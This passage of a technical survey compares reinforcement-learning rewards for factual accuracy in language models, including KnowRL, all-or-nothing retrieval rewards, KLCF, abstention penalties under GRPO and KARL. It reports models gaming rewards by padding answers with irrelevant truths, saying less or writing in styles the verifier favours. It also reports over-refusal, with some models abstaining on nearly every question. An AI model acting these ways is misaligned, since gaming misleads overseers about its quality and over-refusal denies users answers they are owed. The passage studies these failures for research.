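If the format is right and the passages support 60% of the reasoning, a correct answer receives a reward of 3.6, a refusal 2.6 and a wrong answer 0.6. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a related reward, which adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a score for the final answer. This is partly meant to give the policy more feedback than judging the answer alone would.

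Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its wrong answers fell from 234 (78.00%) to 173 (57.67%), its refusals rose from 61 (20.33%) to 122 (40.67%), and its correct answers stayed at 5. The abstract reports the fall in wrong answers as a 20.3% reduction, which means percentage points. After training, the model stopped guessing on about a quarter of the questions it used to get wrong. The supervised baseline gave more correct answers (23), but also more wrong ones (250).

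An ablation on the same model suggests that the document check contributed little to this. All figures are percentages. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition:

| Reward | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA refused | Chinese SimpleQA wrong | GPQA correct | AIME correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.00 | 24.00 | 74.33 | 39.39 | 30.00 |
| Format and support | 80.67 | 17.33 | 75.33 | 47.47 | 40.00 |
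| Format and correctness | 60.67 | 37.33 | 41.00 | 38.89 | 40.00 |
| All three | 57.67 | 40.67 | 58.33 | 36.87 | 33.33 |
| All three, refusal scored −1 | 78.67 | 20.33 | 84.33 | 34.85 | 30.00 |

Adding the support term to the other two removed only nine wrong answers out of 300 on SimpleQA and added 52 wrong answers on the Chinese version. Changing the score for a refusal from +1 to −1 had a much larger effect, so the model seems to have learned caution mainly from the reward for refusing.

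The support term did best on the reasoning tests when combined with only the format reward. With all three terms, GPQA fell from 40.91% before training to 36.87%, while AIME rose from 30.00% to 33.33%, a difference of one problem. Averages over five runs are more reliable, and they rose slightly on both tests, from 45.45% to 46.97% on GPQA and from 29.33% to 34.00% on AIME. A second model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, also improved on both. Training for factual caution therefore doesn't appear to have damaged reasoning.

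The outputs became much shorter during training. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model dropping invented material about topics it lacks information about. That may be right, but rewarding the share of claims that are supported also favours shorter outputs, and output length alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Amatya and colleagues ran the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. It refused 93.0% of them, up from 10.2% for the original model. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. When they repeated the training with the KnowRL paper's settings, the model refused only about 0.2% of the time during training. With the learning rate in the released code, or without the initial supervised stage, refusals rose to nearly 100%. The method's behaviour therefore depends heavily on settings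 unrelated to the documents.

### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, apply rewards to long answers, where a refusal is rarely the best response. They report that online training on factuality alone taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. When they also rewarded detail, an early model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was with claims that were nearly all true, but almost none were about him. It said he was an immigration attorney and that it had no specific details of his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

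Their reward therefore has three parts:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · [better than the reference answer]

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from the untrained model, and the bracket equals 1 if it judges the new answer better and 0 otherwise. An output in the wrong format scores −1. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the five-claim answer about gastroparesis would get 0.50 for precision, 0.014 for detail and, if judged better, 0.1 for relevance.

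They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 generated questions and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the untrained model's:

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Offline, pairs chosen by precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
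| Online, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims in this table, contrary to the warning about shorter answers. The extra 1 in the denominator could be one reason, since it rewards a long list of safe claims. But the win rate fell, which shows that the answers became less relevant. Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail but lowered the win rate further, because the model padded its answers with general truths.

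Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so their headline results come from a reward without the detail term. They attribute the improvement over offline training to both the reward and online learning, but the relevance term seems to account for more of it. In the table, moving online with precision alone raised the win rate by 5.7 points, and adding relevance raised it by another 10.9.

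Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked these results. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce them, but their attempt is inconclusive because it used about a tenth of the training steps and updated only small added matrices. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. None of the five methods they ran on the same test clearly outperformed the untrained model, although this reward produced a small but significant gain on biographies after they filtered out irrelevant claims.

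Their analysis of the reward found that, even with the relevance term, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, so the reward leaves room for padding. This short run doesn't show that training increased padding, however. About 36% of this model's biographies contained such claims, which is at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers (36% to 46%).

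### All-or-nothing scoring

Padding helps a policy only if an extra true claim raises its score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes that incentive with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A 32-billion-parameter model checks the whole answer against eight retrieved passages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

The five-claim answer earns 0 because of the claim about bowel obstruction. Adding five true remarks about the anatomy of the stomach would raise its precision from 0.6 to 0.8 but leave the binary reward at 0. Once the policy deletes the false claim, the reward rises to 1, and further remarks cannot raise it but could lower it. Because the reward follows the open-world rule, it does not penalize the true claim about erythromycin, but it also would not penalize a claim about an invented drug.

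They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with precision as measured by VeriScore:

| Result (%) | Untrained | Precision reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The two rewards removed similar numbers of wrong claims from long answers, but only the precision reward made the answers much less helpful. Three variants help to explain why. Converting precision into a pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5 still reduced quality. So did rewarding the share of claims that no passage contradicts, because the policy shifted towards true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier scored highly.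 Removing wrong claims without making answers much less helpful therefore seems to require judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit.

This comparison partly favours the method, because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, then used the same benchmarks to show that general ability had survived. The precision-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell by more than that limit, so the rule doesn't seem to have constrained both models equally.

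All-or-nothing scoring further strengthens the incentive to say less. In the example with five possible claims, stating only the safest would earn the reward 99% of the time, while stating all five would earn it only 41% of the time, if their errors are independent and the verifier catches each one. "I don't know" always earns 1 because it contradicts nothing. The KL penalty is the main restraint, because the reference model normally gives full answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001, the policy collapsed into short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Their 8-billion-parameter model used the lower value, so the collapse presumably occurred in the 4-billion-parameter one. If so, β has to be tuned separately for each model.

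After training, the final 8-billion-parameter model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was as high as before training, so the model had not forgotten the answers. Its refusals were much better targeted at wrong answers than those of KnowRL's models, although those models had few correct answers to lose on SimpleQA because it is so hard for them.

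### KLCF: using what the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method that uses the model's own prior knowledge as the standard for its answers. KLCF needs an external source only before reinforcement learning. For each question, the base model writes eight answers. A program extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details, form a checklist of things the model knows and can express. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small model that estimates whether a new claim is true.

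During reinforcement learning, the verifier marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The main part of the reward is

R = κ · recall + γ · precision + μ · truthfulness

Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer gets right. Precision is the share it gets right among the checklist items it covers. Truthfulness is the small model's average score for all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. Smaller terms reward correct format and general quality, and penalise excessive length.

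Suppose the checklist has four items, and the answer gets two right, contradicts one and omits one. Recall is 0.50 and precision is 0.67. If truthfulness is 0.80, the weights that Li and colleagues prefer (¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness) give a reward of 0.69. An answer that states only one safe fact from the checklist could score 1 for precision and nearly 1 for truthfulness, but its recall would be 0.25, so its reward could reach only about 0.81, compared with 1 for a complete and correct answer.

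The ablation on Qwen2.5-14B shows what happens without the recall term. LongWiki and LongFact are benchmarks of long factual answers, and recall in the table counts supported claims up to a target of 32:

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8 |
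| Both, preferred weights | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6 |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall on LongWiki. This is direct evidence that a model can game the reward by saying less, though recall on the two other benchmarks stayed close to the base model's. The win rates are less impressive than they look because they are measured against a base model with no instruction training.

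A simpler reward achieved much of KLCF's improvement. Li and colleagues started from a model with supervised training and rewarded precision plus the number of claims, which raised F1 on LongWiki from 0.494 to 0.610. Rewarding precision alone gave an F1 of only 0.510, while KLCF reached 0.651.

KLCF's main limitation is that it can't teach the model new facts. If none of the eight answers mentions metoclopramide, the checklist won't either, and the policy gets no recall credit for learning about the drug. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to reliably express what it already knows. It is a serious restriction for someone who wants to train a model on a specialist collection of documents.

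### What each check costs

A training run may need many thousands of reward calls, so speed matters. Li and colleagues timed KLCF and two split-and-check methods, FActScore and VeriScore, on 50 outputs, with as much of the work as possible running in parallel:

| Method | Seconds per call | Searches | Tokens read and written |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 10.6 | 52 | 62,600 |
| VeriScore | 10.9 | 33 | 337,500 |
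| KLCF | 2.0 | 0 | 2,300 |

In actual training, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per step with KLCF and 1,056 with FActScore. This is about an eightfold difference, although the paper reports a 5.4-fold one. Preparing KLCF's checklists and truthfulness model took 20 hours, and the time saved on rewards would make up for that after about 78 steps.

Checking against documents can also be made much faster. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but they needed 32 high-end GPUs for the verifier, as many as for updating the policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues process two to four times as many answers in the same time as with VeriScore, because their verifier reads each answer once instead of claim by claim. They also collect the web pages before training starts, so the reward needs no live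 search.

These papers don't report how long graph lookups take. Path coverage needs neither a search nor a call to a language model, so it must take far less time per output than any of these methods. A verifier that looks up free-form claims in a graph would save less time, because it could skip the search for passages but would still have to split the output into claims and link them to the graph.

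## Negative rewards for contradicting the source

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else does not reward the policy for abstaining when it is unsure, because a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention. If a verifier can recognise answers that contradict the source, the designer can subtract points for them. The right penalty depends on how confident the policy should be before it answers. The training algorithm also matters, because GRPO can cancel the penalty or replace it with a different one.

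### When silence beats guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an answer that contradicts the source earns −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − L(1 − p)

Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Take a policy whose answer "metoclopramide" has an 80% chance of being right:

| Penalty L | Answering pays if p exceeds | Expected reward at p = 0.8 |
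|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow. A designer who wants a threshold of t must set the penalty to t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating both the threshold and the penalty in test instructions.

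Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has little effect by itself. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. Newer models may respond better, but this result is a reason to apply the penalty during training.

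The reward for abstaining also moves the threshold. If the reward is a for a correct answer, s for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being correct exceeds (s + L)/(a + L). KnowRL scores correct answers 2, refusals 1 and wrong answers −1, which puts the threshold at two thirds. Scoring refusals −1 instead lowers it to zero, which is consistent with the surge in wrong answers after that change.

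### If missing facts count as errors

The formula assumes that the verifier correctly identifies every answer as true or false. When the source is incomplete, let c be the chance that it confirms a true answer and d the chance that it contradicts a false one. The verifier labels all other answers unsupported.

If the designer penalises unsupported answers like contradicted ones, the policy earns 1 with probability pc and loses L otherwise. The threshold rises to L/((1 + L)c). If unsupported answers earn 0 instead, the expected reward is pc − L(1 − p)d, and the threshold becomes Ld/(c + Ld). For a source that confirms 80% of true answers and contradicts 20% of false ones, the thresholds are:

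| Source and reward | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete source | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Incomplete, unsupported answers penalised | 0.63 | 0.94 | never answer |
| Incomplete, unsupported answers earn 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

At L = 9, even a policy that is always right would lose a point per answer on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2), so it scores higher by not answering. The same is true whenever c is below L/(1 + L). If the policy can learn which topics the graph leaves out, it will stop answering questions about those topics specifically. In the running example, the answer "erythromycin" would lose L points every time, so the policy should never give it, however sure it is.

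Scoring unsupported answers 0 has the opposite problem, because most false answers go unpenalized. The effective penalty is L × d/c, here a quarter of L, so a designer who wants a threshold of 0.75 would need L = 12. With a penalty that large, verifier errors do more harm, because each true answer wrongly marked as contradicted also loses 12 points. A small penalty for unsupported answers is a reasonable compromise. Its best size depends on c and d, which a designer can estimate by running the verifier on answers that people have checked.

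### What GRPO does to the size of a penalty

These thresholds follow from expected rewards, but GRPO learns from advantages. When a group contains only two reward levels, their sizes cancel. If f is the share of outputs with the higher reward, the advantages are

A_high = √((1 − f)/f) and A_low = −√(f/(1 − f))

whatever the two rewards are. With one right answer out of four, the right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This is true for rewards of 1 and 0, for 0.1 and −1, and for 1 and −100. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and even a penalty of 100 does nothing to discourage them.

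A third level makes the size matter again. Suppose one output is right, two are wrong and one abstains. With L = 1, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, and their mean is −0.25. Abstaining comes out above the mean, so training makes it more likely although its reward is zero. Here is the same group with other penalties:

| L | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
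| 1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |
| 9 | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.89 |

Under GRPO, raising the penalty L above 1 hardly changes the advantage of a wrong answer. It mainly narrows the gap in advantage between abstaining and answering correctly, so a severe penalty works mostly by encouraging the model to abstain.

Abstaining still scores above the group's mean, and so has a positive advantage, when the share of right answers among the attempts is below the threshold L/(1 + L). In this group the share is one third, which is below the threshold for L = 1 but would be above it for L = 0.4.

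But once the policy abstains most of the time, the threshold changes. A group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer has only two reward levels, so the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, as Che and colleagues prove. At L = 9, training would encourage answers with a 60% chance of being right, even though they lose 3 points on average. Variants such as Dr. GRPO subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so they keep the designer's penalty.

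### The reward ablation on medical questions

Kansal and Jha compared six rewards on their 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. The ordinary binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while the negative reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. Their multiple-choice questions don't allow abstention, so the model can't learn to abstain from either reward.

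| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.86 |
| SFT, then path reward only | 79.29 |
| SFT, then path and ordinary binary | 68.03 |
| SFT, then ordinary binary only | 79.46 |
| SFT, then negative binary only | 79.54 |
| SFT, then all rewards | 55.21 |
| SFT, then path and negative binary | 82.20 |

When each binary reward is used alone, the results differ by 0.08 points, or about three of the 3,675 test questions. This near tie is expected from the algebra, because each reward has only two levels.

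However, they differ by 14 points when combined with the path reward. Kansal and Jha conclude that the ordinary binary reward can be unstable alongside the path reward and that penalising wrong answers fixes this. It's hard to see how the size of the penalty could have this effect, because with two outputs per question, only the order of the rewards matters.

If both outputs are right or both are wrong, the one with the higher path score ranks higher under either scheme. If only one is right, the wrong output ranks higher when its path score exceeds the other's by more than 1.0 under the ordinary scheme, or by more than 1.1 under the negative scheme. The schemes therefore rank the outputs differently only when this gap is between 1.0 and 1.1. For the four-word path from diabetes mellitus to metoclopramide, the possible path scores are 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. No two of these differ by 1.0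 to 1.1, so training on that question would be identical under both schemes unless the factor for repetitive text changed a score.

This calculation, made without rerunning the experiment, assumes that training divided by the standard deviation and that every run used the published path formula. The explanation would still fail without the division. Once the mean is subtracted, only the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer matters, and that difference is 1 under one scheme and 1.1 under the other.

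A gap of 14 points is also far too large to be sampling noise in the test, so the training runs must have diverged by chance or because of some unreported difference. Kansal and Jha give one accuracy per configuration and report no repeated runs, so we can't tell which. This also makes the best result less certain, because adding the path reward to the negative binary reward gained 2.66 points, much less than the unexplained gap.

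Kansal and Jha's runs without SFT give another reason for caution, because adding the path reward to the ordinary binary reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points at all three training sizes. In total, the path reward lowered accuracy in all four comparisons with the ordinary binary reward and raised it in the only one with the negative version. The run with all rewards, which also rewarded similarity to a written explanation and orderly-looking reasoning, ended below the untrained model's 64.98%. Kansal and Jha suggest that the rewards conflicted or that the model exploited them.

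### Learning from wrong answers alone

Kansal and Jha took their values of 0.1 and −1 from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025). Zhu and colleagues tested the 0.1 weight with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's normalisation, so the weight made learning from right answers ten times weaker. To get the same effect in GRPO, a designer would have to multiply the positive advantages by 0.1 after normalising.

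Their main experiment separated the two halves of the training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems with eight attempts at each, and updated it only on right answers, only on wrong answers, or on both. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right:

| Training (%) | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
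|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers produced nearly all of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy on MATH and preserved the variety of the model's answers. Training only on right answers reduced that variety, so the model could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model could solve within 256 attempts. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the results at 256 attempts differ by a few problems.

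The gradient explains the difference. Before each token, the model gives every candidate v a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities π_v. When an output containing token y turns out to be wrong, the update changes the scores in proportion to

- −π_y(1 − π_y) for the sampled token y
- +π_y · π_v for every other token v

The probability taken from y therefore goes to the other candidates, and the more likely ones gain the most. A right answer reverses both signs, so the probability of its own token rises and that of every alternative falls.

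In mathematics this works well if the correct step is already among the likely alternatives. The untrained model solved 96.9% of MATH problems within 256 attempts, so it usually was. Factual questions don't guarantee this. Suppose the policy must name a drug for gastroparesis and has three candidates, each treated as one token. Omeprazole reduces stomach acid and loperamide slows the gut, so neither is right. Training penalises omeprazole first and then, once loperamide has become the likeliest answer, penalises that too:

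| Candidate | Before | After penalising omeprazole | After also penalising loperamide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole (false) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Loperamide (false) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Metoclopramide (true) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

These numbers come from the formula above with a step size of 4, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible. The first penalty helps the other false answer more than the true one. The second penalty puts the true answer ahead, but only if the verifier also flags loperamide as false. If the graph has no entry on loperamide and unsupported answers earn 0, loperamide might keep most of its gain. With hundreds of possible drugs instead of three, the model would have to sample many more false answers and be penalized for them.

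The true answer also gains little if the policy gives it very low probability. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that negative training refines a model's existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviour. They tested two Qwen models that were already strong in mathematics, and didn't include factual tasks. So the method seems promising for facts a model has learned but often gets wrong, but it is a poor way to teach facts that exist only in the source.

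The kind of wrong answer the policy learns from may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning. In a graph, a near miss might be a triple with the right entities and the wrong relation. Path coverage ignores relations, so a designer would need a verifier that checks them.

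### Three reward levels in practice

When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, other responses become more likely, and "I don't know" can also be one of them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) encourages this directly with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model checks each answer against a reference answer, so the penalty is for disagreeing with that reference, not for contradicting a graph or document.

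The middle reward level lets training favor abstaining over answering wrongly. If a group has two outputs, one that abstains and one that is wrong, a reward of −1 for both gives no learning signal. With three levels, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on its test questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The last three rows vary the reward for abstaining:

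| Training | Threshold | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.5 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| SFT | – | 49.3 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 0 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60.3 |
| Three levels, abstaining −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 57.7 |
| Three levels, abstaining 0 | 0.50 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 56.6 |
| Three levels, abstaining +0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 50.5 |

Compared with the two-level reward, the standard three-level reward halved errors and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points, and 6.1 of those points replaced correct answers. That share, 63%, is what one would expect from questions with a chance of success between the two thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the added abstentions replaced correct answers, although the thresholds suggest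 25% to 50%. The model trained with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining was apparently still guessing at questions it would almost always get wrong.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best. But they judge the models by accuracy minus the error rate, which counts an abstention as 0, just as the neutral reward does. If an abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score 51.6, and the model trained with the neutral reward would score 49.2.

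*TIAR* (2026) criticises this reward for fixing the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. The criticism seems mistaken, because the threshold should depend on how harmful an error is, and a policy with a fixed threshold will still abstain more often on harder questions. *TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 when every attempt in the group fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This reward is 0 at a success rate of one half, so the threshold stays at 0.5 and the change only strengthens the incentive on either side of it.

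Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied L, the penalty for errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with Dr. GRPO, so the size of L should have its full effect. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With L between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. At L = 20, it abstained on everything.

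On competition mathematics with a larger model, the same approach had a milder effect. Raising L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%. With L = 1, errors fell to 6.25%, and the model still answered 87.6% of problems correctly. The same trade-off appeared on medical exam questions, including a test set not used in training.

### Over-refusal

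A policy over-refuses when it abstains on questions it would probably answer correctly. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, using the same three-level reward that had worked well for Wei and colleagues. They found over-refusal, with Qwen2.5-7B abstaining on 83% of the test questions after training.

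They trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. Abstaining has the higher reward in every such group, so it always gets a positive advantage. In one run with small batches, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. All rewards in a group were then equal, and learning stopped.

Their method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group:

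- If at least one output is right, right answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
- If no output is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so that groups of errors and abstentions have no effect. In the second, every question uses the new reward. The table gives correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers in per cent. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions that the models did not train on:

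| Reward | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, BioASQ | Qwen, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| 1 if correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Three levels | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

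On every test and with both models, KARL gave more correct answers than the three-level reward and also more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error cancels one correct answer, KARL scores higher than the three-level reward for Llama on Natural Questions (26.0 against 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). If each error cancels three, KARL scores lower for both models. Gao, Huang and colleagues use their own reliability score and claim the best result on every test, but their table shows the three-level reward ahead for Qwen on the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

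KARL's reward probably causes its extra errors. A single correct answer in a group makes abstaining as bad as being wrong. If a policy has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time. KARL therefore encourages guessing on many questions where the policy is usually wrong. Each group also has at most two reward levels, so GRPO would cancel any increase in the penalty. For a medical system in which errors are much worse than abstaining, the three-level reward may be the better starting point.

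Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea with less success. Before training, they looked for questions that the model never got right in 256 attempts, and then rewarded it for abstaining on those. Unlike KARL, which updates its estimate at every step, their method kept the labels fixed while the model changed, which may be why it slightly lowered their average score.

The first stage matters because GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples. When Gao, Huang and colleagues used the plain reward for all questions in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining and did not resume in the second stage. When they skipped the plain reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.0%, compared with 42.7% for the full method.

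The KL penalty should keep the policy from ceasing to answer, but Che and colleagues explain why it can fail. Let P be the probability that the policy answers at all. The reward's push towards silence and the KL penalty's push back towards answering are both proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The penalty's push is therefore very weak once the policy has almost stopped answering.

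The KL penalty for never answering is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, never answering has a KL divergence of about 2.1, which subtracts 0.085 points with β = 0.04. By comparison, answering everything with 40% accuracy and L = 3 loses 1.4 points per question. The policy also stops answering questions it can answer, because the same weights control how likely it is to answer easy and hard questions. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened within ten training steps. However, the proof covers a simplified policy, and in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments a slightly larger β did prevent a collapse into uninformative answers.

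Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state a confidence c. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another, 1 − (Y − c)², for its confidence, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The user then hides any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L), and can change L without retraining.

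It is unclear whether this works better than training with a penalty. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered together. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with a model trained to state its confidence. The two approaches scored the same when errors were not penalized, and the penalty-trained models scored higher when they were. But each penalty-trained model suits only one range of penalties. A single model that read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to changes in it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train one model for several thresholds also failed, and proposes a new method.

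## Combining the reward with ordinary training losses

Rewards and penalties only move probability between answers that the policy samples. If the policy never names metoclopramide, penalising its other answers is a very slow way to teach it the drug. Most systems therefore combine the reward with a loss that uses reference outputs or a reference model. In the formulas below, y* is a reference output, y is an output that the policy samples, and R is the reward. There are four common ways to combine them:

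1. Run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Minimise L_SFT = −log π_θ(y*|q), then start from the resulting weights and maximise E[R(q, y)].
2. Minimise one weighted sum, L = λ₁ · L_SFT − λ₂ · E[R(q, y)].
3. Maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, E[R(q, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which uses a reference model as the anchor instead of reference outputs.
4. Use the verifier's verdicts to pick a better output y⁺ and a worse output y⁻ for each prompt, and train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The loss is −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y⁺|q)/π_ref(y⁺|q)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|q)/π_ref(y⁻|q))]).

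Many systems use more than one of these methods. Fonseka and Jha, for example, run SFT first and then use a KL penalty with β = 0.08.

### The gradient of a weighted sum

A program computes the reward, so training can't differentiate it. It can differentiate the probability of each output, and because ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient of the average reward is the average of R(q, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|q) over the policy's own outputs. Subtracting a baseline from R gives an advantage A, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. For one reference output and one sampled output, a training step therefore moves the weights in the direction

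λ₁ · ∇log π_θ(y*|q) + λ₂ · A · ∇log π_θ(y|q)

The λ₁ term always makes the reference more likely. The λ₂ term makes the sampled output more or less likely, depending on the sign of A.

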